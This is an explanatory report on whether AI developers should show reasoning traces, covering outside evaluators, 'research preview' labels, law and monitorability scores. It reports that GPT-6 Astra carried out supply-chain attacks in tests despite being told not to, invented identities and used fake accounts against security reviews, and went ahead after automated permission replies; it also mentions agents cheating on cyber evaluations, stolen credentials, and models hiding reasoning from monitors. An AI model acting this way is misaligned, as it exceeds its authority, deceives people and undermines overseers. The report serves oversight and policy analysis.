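The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. It gave the model a simulated security exercise, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, to see whether it would attack software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others will install) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

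In these attacks, Astra invented identities to win the trust of a software project's maintainers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. These actions were visible without the traces. The traces mattered most for Astra's requests for permission, since they showed that it sometimes went ahead after recognizing that a reply was probably automated. That reply had told it only to use its best judgement. The two older models never asked for permission.

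Someone who saw only the actions might therefore have considered Astra the most careful of the three models. The trace makes the request for permission look more like a formality, at least in some runs. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model justified its actions by saying that the attack was not dangerous or not forbidden. The agents in July had often written plainly that they were breaking the rules. Astra's arguments are harder to interpret, because a model that has misread its instructions could write the same thing as one looking for an excuse.

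AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings weren't real. Raw traces can reveal this awareness only when the model writes it down. In July, AISI had reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the trace. After its own tests of Astra, the company wrote in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that auditors need techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

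AISI's work was also useful because AISI chose its own test. It found Astra more prone to unauthorized attacks than Sol, while OpenAI found the opposite in its own test with an off-limits target. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

As a government body, AISI doesn't rely on OpenAI for money, but it does rely on the company for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. The arrangement was still working in December 2026, when Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the safeguards disabled.

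### What have Anthropic and OpenAI promised since?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also commits them to using outside auditors.

The companies then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with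 before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

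Even METR's access has exceptions that limit what it can learn from reasoning traces. Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data with METR, so it may see little of how Claude reasons when customers use it. They are also not allowed to share details of a model's architecture, even though architecture can make a trace less informative, as the dispute over Astra's recurrent depth showed. If METR found that a new Claude model wrote down less of its reasoning, it might be unable to learn whether the model's design was the cause.

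OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice but argues the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator some of its internal resources, depending on the assessment. Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to reasoning traces, because one of the four claims it will test is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts to subvert its safeguards. Goodfire will study models' internal computations, which might help when a model writes little.

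| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main restrictions | Seven agreed questions; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | Access limited to what the assessment needs |
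| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo plans two reports, but four months from the date of the agreement is in March 2027, so in December 2026 the public could judge the arrangement mainly by its terms.

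### How do the October dismissals affect outside scrutiny?

In October, between the pledges and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper that urged developers to keep traces readable. According to the Associated Press (2026), Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as part of his job. In an open letter, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability and had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

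OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns or for good-faith mistakes. The researchers deny being the source of The Information's article about less monitorable architectures, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They say senior executives and board members knew of their outside contacts. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

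Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make evaluators' work harder. Evaluators can't tell from a set of traces alone how someone collected it or what is missing. The Hugging Face investigators learned these details by talking to nine OpenAI researchers. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outside groups, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company needs rules against leaking secrets, but employees will share less if they don't know what those rules cover. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator. The letter urged the company not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning its evaluators, and the November agreements suggest that it hasn't.

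### Does the law give evaluators a right to read traces?

The European Union comes closest, through its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to TNW, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must cover their tests and safeguards and include reports from external evaluators, along with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to submit only flattering examples, but the samples need not include any reasoning.

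Another part of the code, on monitoring models after release, asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to those models' chains of thought, "if available". It exempts models that are about as safe as ones already assessed. The duty covers only evaluators, so a company can meet it while showing customers only summaries of the reasoning. A developer can also comply if its model writes out very little reasoning for evaluators to read.

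American state law is weaker on this point. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives evaluators or the public a right to read a model's reasoning.

### How much can a few evaluators check?

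Even evaluators with full access can't read everything. Many of the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to several million tokens. If they averaged one million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them. Newer models make the task larger, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's latest test used 73.1 million tokens.

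The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. OpenAI supplied these agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not clearly call this deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Evaluators could compare the findings of models from several companies, though a developer would have to let a rival's model read its traces or run an open model on its own premises.

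There are also few qualified evaluators. METR investigated the July attack, works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but leave each laboratory with even fewer evaluators to choose from. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice.

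Larger firms could supply more people, but they may have other business with the companies they examine. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Nonprofits that refuse payment avoid this conflict but must find money elsewhere.

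Access also varies from one developer to another. In November, Redwood Research reported that it could not tell from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 whether the company deliberately trains on the models' reasoning. Anyone deciding how far to trust a trace needs to know this, and an evaluator with access to training records might find out quickly.

Restricted access helps ordinary users least. An evaluator may discover that a model often breaks its instructions, but can't tell a particular customer why an agent deleted her files. She still has only the summary, if she has even that. Evaluators with raw access could at least measure how much such summaries leave out, but none of the four claims Apollo has agreed to test covers this.

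## What does the label "research preview" change about a release?

Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning for almost a year, so it was well placed to find out what ordinary users gain from seeing it. It called the display a "research preview". Companies use this phrase, like "beta" and "experimental", for things they may change or withdraw. The phrase has no agreed technical meaning, and using it doesn't commit a company to doing research or to any test, date or condition for deciding whether to keep the product.

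Some readers still expected research. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the visible traces as a preview "while Anthropic examines how they affect user interactions with the model". Anthropic's announcement mentioned no such study, only a plan to reconsider whether to show reasoning in later models.

### A provisional feature in a finished model

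Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a full release, and Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, including reasoning. Only the visibility of the reasoning was provisional. When a company withdraws a preview model, software built on it stops working until the customer switches to another model. Most software keeps running if the company only withdraws a feature like visible reasoning, and the change is noticed by the people who were reading the text.

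Programmers could easily have missed the warning that the reasoning traces were provisional. Anthropic marked another new feature, longer outputs, as "beta" in its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and programmers had to add a line to their requests to switch that feature on. Anthropic did not call raw reasoning a preview on the same page, and anyone who turned on extended thinking received it in the ordinary response format.

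Anthropic could have put visible traces behind a similar switch, as it does today with its "updates" setting for progress notes. It rejects any request for that setting that lacks a dated beta code. Customers who have to add such a code know they are relying on something temporary. Anthropic also learns how many customers want the feature, which would have helped it decide whether to keep raw traces.

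### What have other previews involved?

Other companies have used similar labels for whole models and products. The number of users and the amount of safety information varied widely.

| Release | What was provisional | Who had access | Safety documents | How the preview ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The whole product | Anyone who signed up, free of charge | A list of limitations in the announcement; no system card | OpenAI began selling subscriptions in February 2023 and later dropped the label |
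| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | The model | Paying ChatGPT users and some API customers | System card at launch | The finished o1 replaced it in ChatGPT in December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces, February 2025 | One feature | Customers with extended thinking | System card at launch | Summaries in the next models; retirement of this model in February 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, March 2025 | The model | Paying Gemini users and anyone in AI Studio; free Gemini users within days | None at first; a model card about three weeks later | General release in June 2025 |
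| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model | Selected organisations | System card and risk report | Deprecated in June 2026, with no retirement date by late November |

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", which is close to what people might expect from a research preview. But OpenAI didn't limit the number of users or the length of the trial. Sam Altman reported a million users within five days, and analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

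With o1-preview, the label referred to an early version of the model and had nothing to do with whether users could read its reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw trace in both the preview and the finished o1.

Google cited the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain why it had not yet published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics objected that the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety work. Google said it was meeting those commitments. The critics had the better argument, because an unsafe answer does the same damage whether or not the company considers the model finished.

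Anthropic did nearly the reverse with Claude Mythos Preview, documenting the model at length but giving it to few customers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the company stopped recommending Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but still lists its retirement date as "To be announced". Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but that promise may not cover Mythos Preview customers because the model went only to selected organisations.

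A developer can also restrict a model because of a test result instead of relying on a label. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because the model had reached a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI described the tests behind its decision, including one in which Astra took over a browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI, which wrote the threshold and judged the result itself, but they could see what had caused the restriction and argue about whether the evidence supported it. Anthropic gave its customers no comparable way to judge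 whether the preview of raw traces should continue.

### What happened to the 2025 preview?

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic started two research previews, one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning traces and one of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. When it announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, it made Claude Code generally available, citing "extensive positive feedback" during the preview. In the same announcement, it introduced reasoning summaries for the new models but didn't mention the preview of raw traces or anything it had learned from it.

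Anthropic said it had made the change "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). This suggests the company was motivated by security rather than by colder tone or poor faithfulness, two other drawbacks it had listed in February. The statement doesn't show whether Anthropic was more worried about jailbreaks or about copying.

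The details of the change don't settle this either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models says that a smaller model summarized only the longer traces, about 5% of the total. An attacker who wanted to know why Claude had refused a request could still read most traces in full. Someone trying to copy the model could also have collected 1,000 complete traces with about 1,050 requests, though they would have been the shorter ones. Long traces may be the most valuable for training another model to reason at length, so summarizing only those fits a worry about copying somewhat better than a worry about jailbreaks. But it would also make sense if the company thought users would not want to read very long texts.

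The system card also makes it less likely that Anthropic based the change on its formal assessment of each model's danger. The company released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make weapons. It released Sonnet 4 at Level 2, the same level as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it summarized both new models' traces in the same way. Sonnet 4 was still more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so capability may have influenced the decision even if the safety level did not.

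Customers who wanted every trace in full could ask Anthropic's sales team for a "Developer Mode". Anthropic offered it for advanced prompt engineering (refining instructions to a model) and did not mention safety research. By October 2025, Anthropic said such access was for "rare cases".

The preview partly continued after May, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned raw traces. Anthropic announced on 28 October that it would retire the model and did so on 19 February 2026, 360 days after releasing it. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and there is no sign that anything it learned about visible reasoning influenced the date. It acknowledges that retirements deprive researchers of models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". Anyone studying how Claude's raw traces affected users had to stop, unless a cloud company such as Amazon, which sets its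 own retirement dates, kept the model longer.

By October 2025, the label had disappeared from Anthropic's instructions to users. A help page from that month, which covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, told people to click on the "Thinking" section to see a "thought process summary" and did not mention a preview. In its documentation for programmers from the same month, Anthropic instead presented the summary as provisional, warning that "summarization behavior is subject to change".

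These changes left some users unsure what they were reading. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* pointed out that the system cards of recent Claude models no longer specified whether the 5% figure applied. He guessed that Anthropic still showed most traces unsummarized, because the text felt natural and resembled what he remembered of Claude 4's reasoning.

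Anthropic promised to weigh the pros and cons of showing users the model's reasoning. It didn't promise to publish the result, and it doesn't appear to have done so. It did publish research on faithfulness, one of its original concerns. Its experiment with hints came out during the preview, and the Claude 4 system card has a section on the same problem. But Anthropic could have done that work with private traces. It needed to show traces to the public to find out whether users came to trust the right answers and whether attackers learned anything useful, and it has reported no findings on either question.

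### Can a developer take back reasoning it has shown?

A developer can stop showing new reasoning traces within a day, but it can't retrieve those it has already shown. Anthropic sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning to its customers' software, where they could save it, pass it on to their users or post it online, and retiring the model didn't delete any copies they had made.

How much it helps to end a preview early depends on how many reasoning traces a rival needs. Suppose a rival saves 200 traces a day. After five days it would have 1,000, as many as researchers used in the s1 experiment, so it wouldn't matter whether the preview lasted three months or a year. Collecting the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used would take almost 11 years at that rate, so ending the preview would stop it. A rival with thousands of accounts could collect that many much sooner.

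Jailbreak methods learned from a trace may become less useful when the developer retires the model, though they will keep some of their use if the next model has similar weaknesses. Private information in a saved trace, such as a medical record, stays just as sensitive after the model is retired.

Published traces can also reach later models. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models partly on public internet text from up to March 2025, according to their system card. By then, users had been able to post Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning online for several weeks, so some of it could have ended up in Claude 4's training data. The amount was probably small, and Anthropic filters its data. But this could have happened well before the company decided whether the preview had been a good idea.

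A developer can show hidden traces later but can never fully withdraw traces it has already shown. That is a good reason to begin with a small audience when the possible harm is large. It doesn't justify waiting forever, because users who accept wrong answers in the meantime also suffer losses that the developer can't reverse. Some benefits of publication last too. Researchers who saved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces can still study them, though they can no longer generate more.

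The label does more to limit expectations. A customer who knows that a feature may vanish has less reason to build on it and weaker grounds for complaint if it is removed. But Google's experience suggests that people come to depend on previews anyway. Developers were angry when Google removed Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning from AI Studio, even though the model was still a preview.

### Does a preview count as a release in law?

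The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all attach duties to the release of a model, and none exempts a model because its developer calls it a preview. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before that point. A free public preview, like ChatGPT in 2022, would therefore probably count as a release today, and so, probably, would a restricted preview for a few business customers in the EU.

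California's law gives developers a little more room to argue that a research preview is not a deployment. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software or hardware, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar exceptions. A company could claim that a research preview is a form of evaluation because it wants to learn from users' feedback. OpenAI's stated aim for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been consistent with that claim. But the claim would be hard to defend once large numbers of people were using the model for their own work, and harder still if they were paying. The exception fits testing by organizations like METR much better.

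Google's argument about its model card would also be riskier now. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. If a court decided that an "experimental" release to the public was a deployment, Google could not wait until general availability to publish the report.

Previews of visible reasoning are different because these laws regulate the release of models, not the display of their reasoning. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a finished model with provisional traces. Calling the traces a preview would not have reduced Anthropic's duties under any of these laws, and turning the display off later would probably not have created new ones.

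### What would make a preview an experiment?

Anthropic could use a preview of visible reasoning to answer several of the questions it left open, but it would have to choose them before the preview started. It might test whether raw traces help people reject wrong answers, help programmers fix faulty prompts faster, and help testers get past the model's safeguards. It would also need a comparison group without access to the raw traces, to tell whether users did well because of the traces or because the model was good.

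The company could randomly assign users to see either raw traces or summaries, then give both groups some questions with known answers. If people who read summaries accepted 54% of the wrong answers and people who read raw traces accepted 50%, the company would need about 2,400 judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each judgement came from a different person. That is far more than the roughly 100 judgements behind each figure in the study by Palod and colleagues, but a large AI company could collect them quickly.

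Random selection would also keep most traces away from copiers. Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If a company showed raw traces to one account in a thousand, about five of those accounts would be chosen on average. With a limit of 50 traces per account, the operation would collect around 270 traces, far fewer than the 1,000 in s1. A company with 2.4 million users could still fill its raw-trace group. Programmers who badly want the traces would object to a lottery, so the company might run a separate trial for verified customers, with similar limits.

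Some harms would take longer to appear than the benefits. Users' accuracy can be measured within weeks, but a rival might need months to train a model on the traces it had collected, and effects on the developer's own next model would take at least as long to appear. The company could fix an end date for the display, publish the results on users soon afterwards, and add the evidence on copying and training later. It should publish the results even if raw traces made no difference, because they would be useful to other developers facing the same choice. It could also keep a set of the traces, with private details removed, for outside researchers to use after the model is retired.

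Finally, the company would have to say in advance what it will do if the results are unclear. It might extend the trial once with more people, or go back to summaries and explain why. Without such a rule, the display will probably last until the company retires the model.

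## What rule should decide disclosure for a more capable model?

A developer that tested visible reasoning on its users would still need a rule for using the results to decide what to disclose from its next, stronger model. It could show everyone the raw traces, or give users summaries and evaluators the raw traces. It could also base the choice on the model's measured risks, or keep the traces secret and publish scores for how well monitors can read them.

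DeepSeek shows everyone the raw trace of R1, but few people recommend this for the strongest models. Even Asimov's Addendum, which argues for wider access, says progress "doesn't require full transparency like DeepSeek's R1 approach". The best argument for full publication is that readers wouldn't have to trust the developer or its chosen evaluators. Evaluators have limited time and look for particular problems, whereas millions of users ask questions no evaluator would think of. Ordinary users, for example, found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump.

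In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that developers should give raw traces to embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but not to the public, because rivals could train on the traces and some contain dangerous information. Several developers already shared raw traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said it may do so when a particular safety question justifies it. Asimov's Addendum would also give access to businesses that use models in critical applications. That would help many of the customers who most need to debug a model, but a rival that wants to train on the traces could also be a paying customer.

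Anthropic's February 2025 statement suggests making disclosure depend on risk, though no developer appears to have published such a rule for reasoning traces. Under a workable version, the developer would test before release how much training on the raw traces improves another model's dangerous skills, how often the traces contain harmful material, and how much they help testers get past safeguards. It would show the traces to users only if every result fell below a limit announced in advance. A small, fairly harmless model would then no longer be treated the same as the most dangerous one. But the developer would write the tests and choose the limits, and it couldn't take back the traces if it later found that the tests had missed something.

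OpenAI comes closest to keeping reasoning secret while publishing scores. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the company hid o1-preview's reasoning "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". In a footnote, he called preventing distillation a secondary reason. His account is closer to OpenAI's 2024 explanation than to Weil's remarks in early 2025. Hiding the traces didn't stop monitorability from falling. It may have prevented a larger fall, but it couldn't prevent one caused by models needing to write less.

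### What researchers asked for in 2025

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, to publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations, and to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model became harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version. A developer that chose a design without readable reasoning could explain that decision in the system card.

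The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) later recommended that the industry develop and publish such tests. Developers have made the most progress on measurement. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released the scoring code and most of the datasets for OpenAI's tests, so other developers can use them.

Davies and Bearman checked how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They chose five kinds of information from a list of 21, and all three companies got the same marks.

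| Information | Question it helps answer | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw traces and relevant design details for qualified outsiders | Does the model still need written reasoning for hard tasks? | Partial |
| Legibility | Can a person follow the trace? | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the reasoning behind the answer? | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor? | Partial |
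| Uplift | How much better does a monitor do with the trace than with the actions alone? | Full |

Even when all three companies report a result, outsiders can't easily compare the results because the companies use different tasks and measures. Davies and Bearman complain about this, but they deliberately avoid prescribing tests, partly because a developer could train a model to do well on a known test. Both concerns are reasonable, and developers could address them by running a shared set of tests, which an outside body would change regularly, alongside any tests of their own.

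There is less evidence that monitorability scores affect release decisions. Davies and Bearman take OpenAI's release of Astra, despite its lower monitorability, as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the scores, because the company had other safety results to weigh against them. But Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider monitorability, and a company can do that and still release a model with any score.

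### Pachocki's limit and a common standard

Three days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In the same essay, he argued that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, and he expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. Together, these statements suggest that OpenAI would stop building larger models if it could no longer monitor them well enough. But Pachocki gave no score at which this would happen, and "as needed" leaves the judgement to OpenAI. He also wanted shared safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

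Four days later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could report. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without writing down a readable step. In a simplified example, a model that passes information through 100 layers before writing each token has a depth of 100. If it repeats all the layers five times before writing, its depth is 500.

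Redwood Research suggests reporting this depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, so that readers have a comparison. Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the design by interviewing employees, if employees also had a way to report false claims. The evaluators would review each company's evidence on monitorability about every six months. The reports would also cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders could then object to a design before the company had built a product around it.

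Researchers disagree about whether companies should promise a result or a design. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is reasoning in a form that people can't read), one participant proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would push the model to succeed at undetected sabotage, to find out what it can do rather than what it normally does. A company that didn't meet this standard could improve its monitor or return to a more readable design.

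Another participant replies that a company would be reluctant to accept a failed test after spending heavily on training the model. Its staff would argue over whether the test was fair, and pressure to use the model would make them more likely to pass it. The tests would also cover only the misbehaviour researchers already know to look for. The critic would add a ban on designs whose reasoning people can't read, and would prefer companies to publish monitorability results instead of promising to reach a score. The proposer answers that it's easier to get a design removed once there is clear evidence of harm. That may be true, but the critic replies that the harm might become clear only after several generations of models, when a company depends on the design.

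In December, OpenAI proposed shared limits that developers could exceed only if they showed adequate safeguards, and it wanted the first check to concern monitorability. The source, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, so the details need caution. According to the summary, OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check. OpenAI also said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop despite such a disadvantage, but not how low monitorability would have to fall before it paused again.

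These proposals all concern whether someone can read and understand a model's reasoning, and none requires a company to show it to customers. A company could pass every check and still return an empty reasoning field. It could also publish every trace from a model that did most of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. That is a strong reason to keep traces readable, but a regulator could hold a company to account using traces that the public never sees.

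### What changes as models become more capable?

A disclosure rule should consider a model's capability separately from its tendency to misbehave, because a model can become more capable and better aligned at the same time, as OpenAI says Astra did. The harm from copying depends mainly on what the model can do, while the value of outsiders detecting misbehavior also depends on how often the model misbehaves.

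| Consideration | With greater capability | With greater risk of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of outside detection | Rises, because each missed fault can do more damage | Rises, because there are more faults to find |
| Harm from copying | Rises, because a copy can gain more dangerous skills | Changes little |
| Informativeness of the trace | Tends to fall, because the model needs to write less | Could fall if the model has aims to conceal |
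| Model's control over the trace | Tends to rise | Matters more, because the model may use it to hide misbehaviour |

Showing a model's reasoning helps outsiders detect faults, but it also allows harmful copying. The case for showing it is weaker when the reasoning trace is less informative, because readers find fewer faults. Such a trace may also be less useful to a copier, though perhaps not to the same degree. If a model can control its trace, readers also have less reason to feel reassured when they find nothing wrong.

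Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Because developers have to supervise many of those messages, it is becoming harder to train them without also training the reasoning. A developer that publishes traces would have to keep the two kinds of text apart.

Evaluators can cope with these changes better than users. If a trace contains little information, an evaluator can run the model again under different conditions, examine its actions or ask to see training records, whereas a user normally has only the text on the screen. Declining monitorability therefore weakens the case for showing raw traces to everyone more than the case for giving evaluators access.

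### A break-even example

Suppose a developer must choose between showing raw traces and summaries for one model over one year. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer should count only the effects of replacing summaries with raw traces, so it should leave out any harm from copying that would happen with summaries anyway.

The model has 20 serious faults that the developer and its evaluators have missed. Users would find two of them (10%) by reading summaries and six (30%) by reading raw traces. Finding each fault prevents $5 million in losses, so the four additional finds would prevent $20 million. Raw traces would also save programmers $4 million worth of time, bringing the added benefit to $24 million.

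But raw traces also raise the chance that someone builds a dangerous copy from 10% to 12%. Such a copy would do $800 million of damage, so the added 2 percentage points cost $16 million on average. Private data and jailbreaks add $3 million. The total added cost is $19 million, which is $5 million less than the added benefit of raw traces.

To find the break-even point, let *d* be the extra share of the faults that users find by reading raw traces:

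20 × *d* × $5 million + $4 million = $19 million

The developer should show raw traces if they increase the share of faults that users find by more than *d* = 15 percentage points compared with summaries.

Suppose the next model is more powerful, so that faults, copies and leaks all do twice as much damage. The table shows what happens if its traces are as informative as before, and if they are half as informative.

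| Millions of dollars, all invented | First model | Stronger model, equally informative traces | Stronger model, less informative traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of faults found | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Losses prevented by finding them | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Programmers' time saved | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Added harm from copying | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Added harm from leaks and jailbreaks | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Net result of showing raw traces | +5 | +6 | −14 |

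Doubling the damage raises the benefits and harms of disclosure by similar amounts, so the choice stays the same and the break-even point moves only from 15% to 17%. The choice reverses when the trace becomes less informative. A developer that hid its traces just because its new model was more capable would be wrong in the middle column but right in the last one. To know which column applies, it would have to measure how informative the traces were.

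Good evaluators can also change which option is better. If they use raw traces to find half of the first model's 20 faults before release, only ten remain for users. Raw traces then prevent $10 million in losses instead of $20 million, and the added benefit of $14 million no longer covers the added cost of $19 million. That supports giving users summaries, but only if the evaluators find the faults and the developer fixes them.

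A company's interests may also differ from the public's. If the developer expected copiers to take $10 million of its sales, it would lose $5 million overall by showing the first model's traces. But rivals would gain much of that $10 million, so the public might still be better off with the raw traces.

The hardest number to estimate is the 2-point increase in the chance of a dangerous copy. For the model in the last column, raw traces would be worth showing if that increase were below about 1.1 points. OpenAI's study measured one part of this, the difference in skill between students trained with and without exact traces. Nobody has shown how such a difference changes the chance of serious harm.

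### What happens when competitors choose differently?

If one company shows everyone its raw reasoning traces while its main rival hides its own, the rival can train on the first company's traces without sharing any itself. Even a company that believed in openness would find that hard to sustain, and it would be giving away more as its model became more capable.

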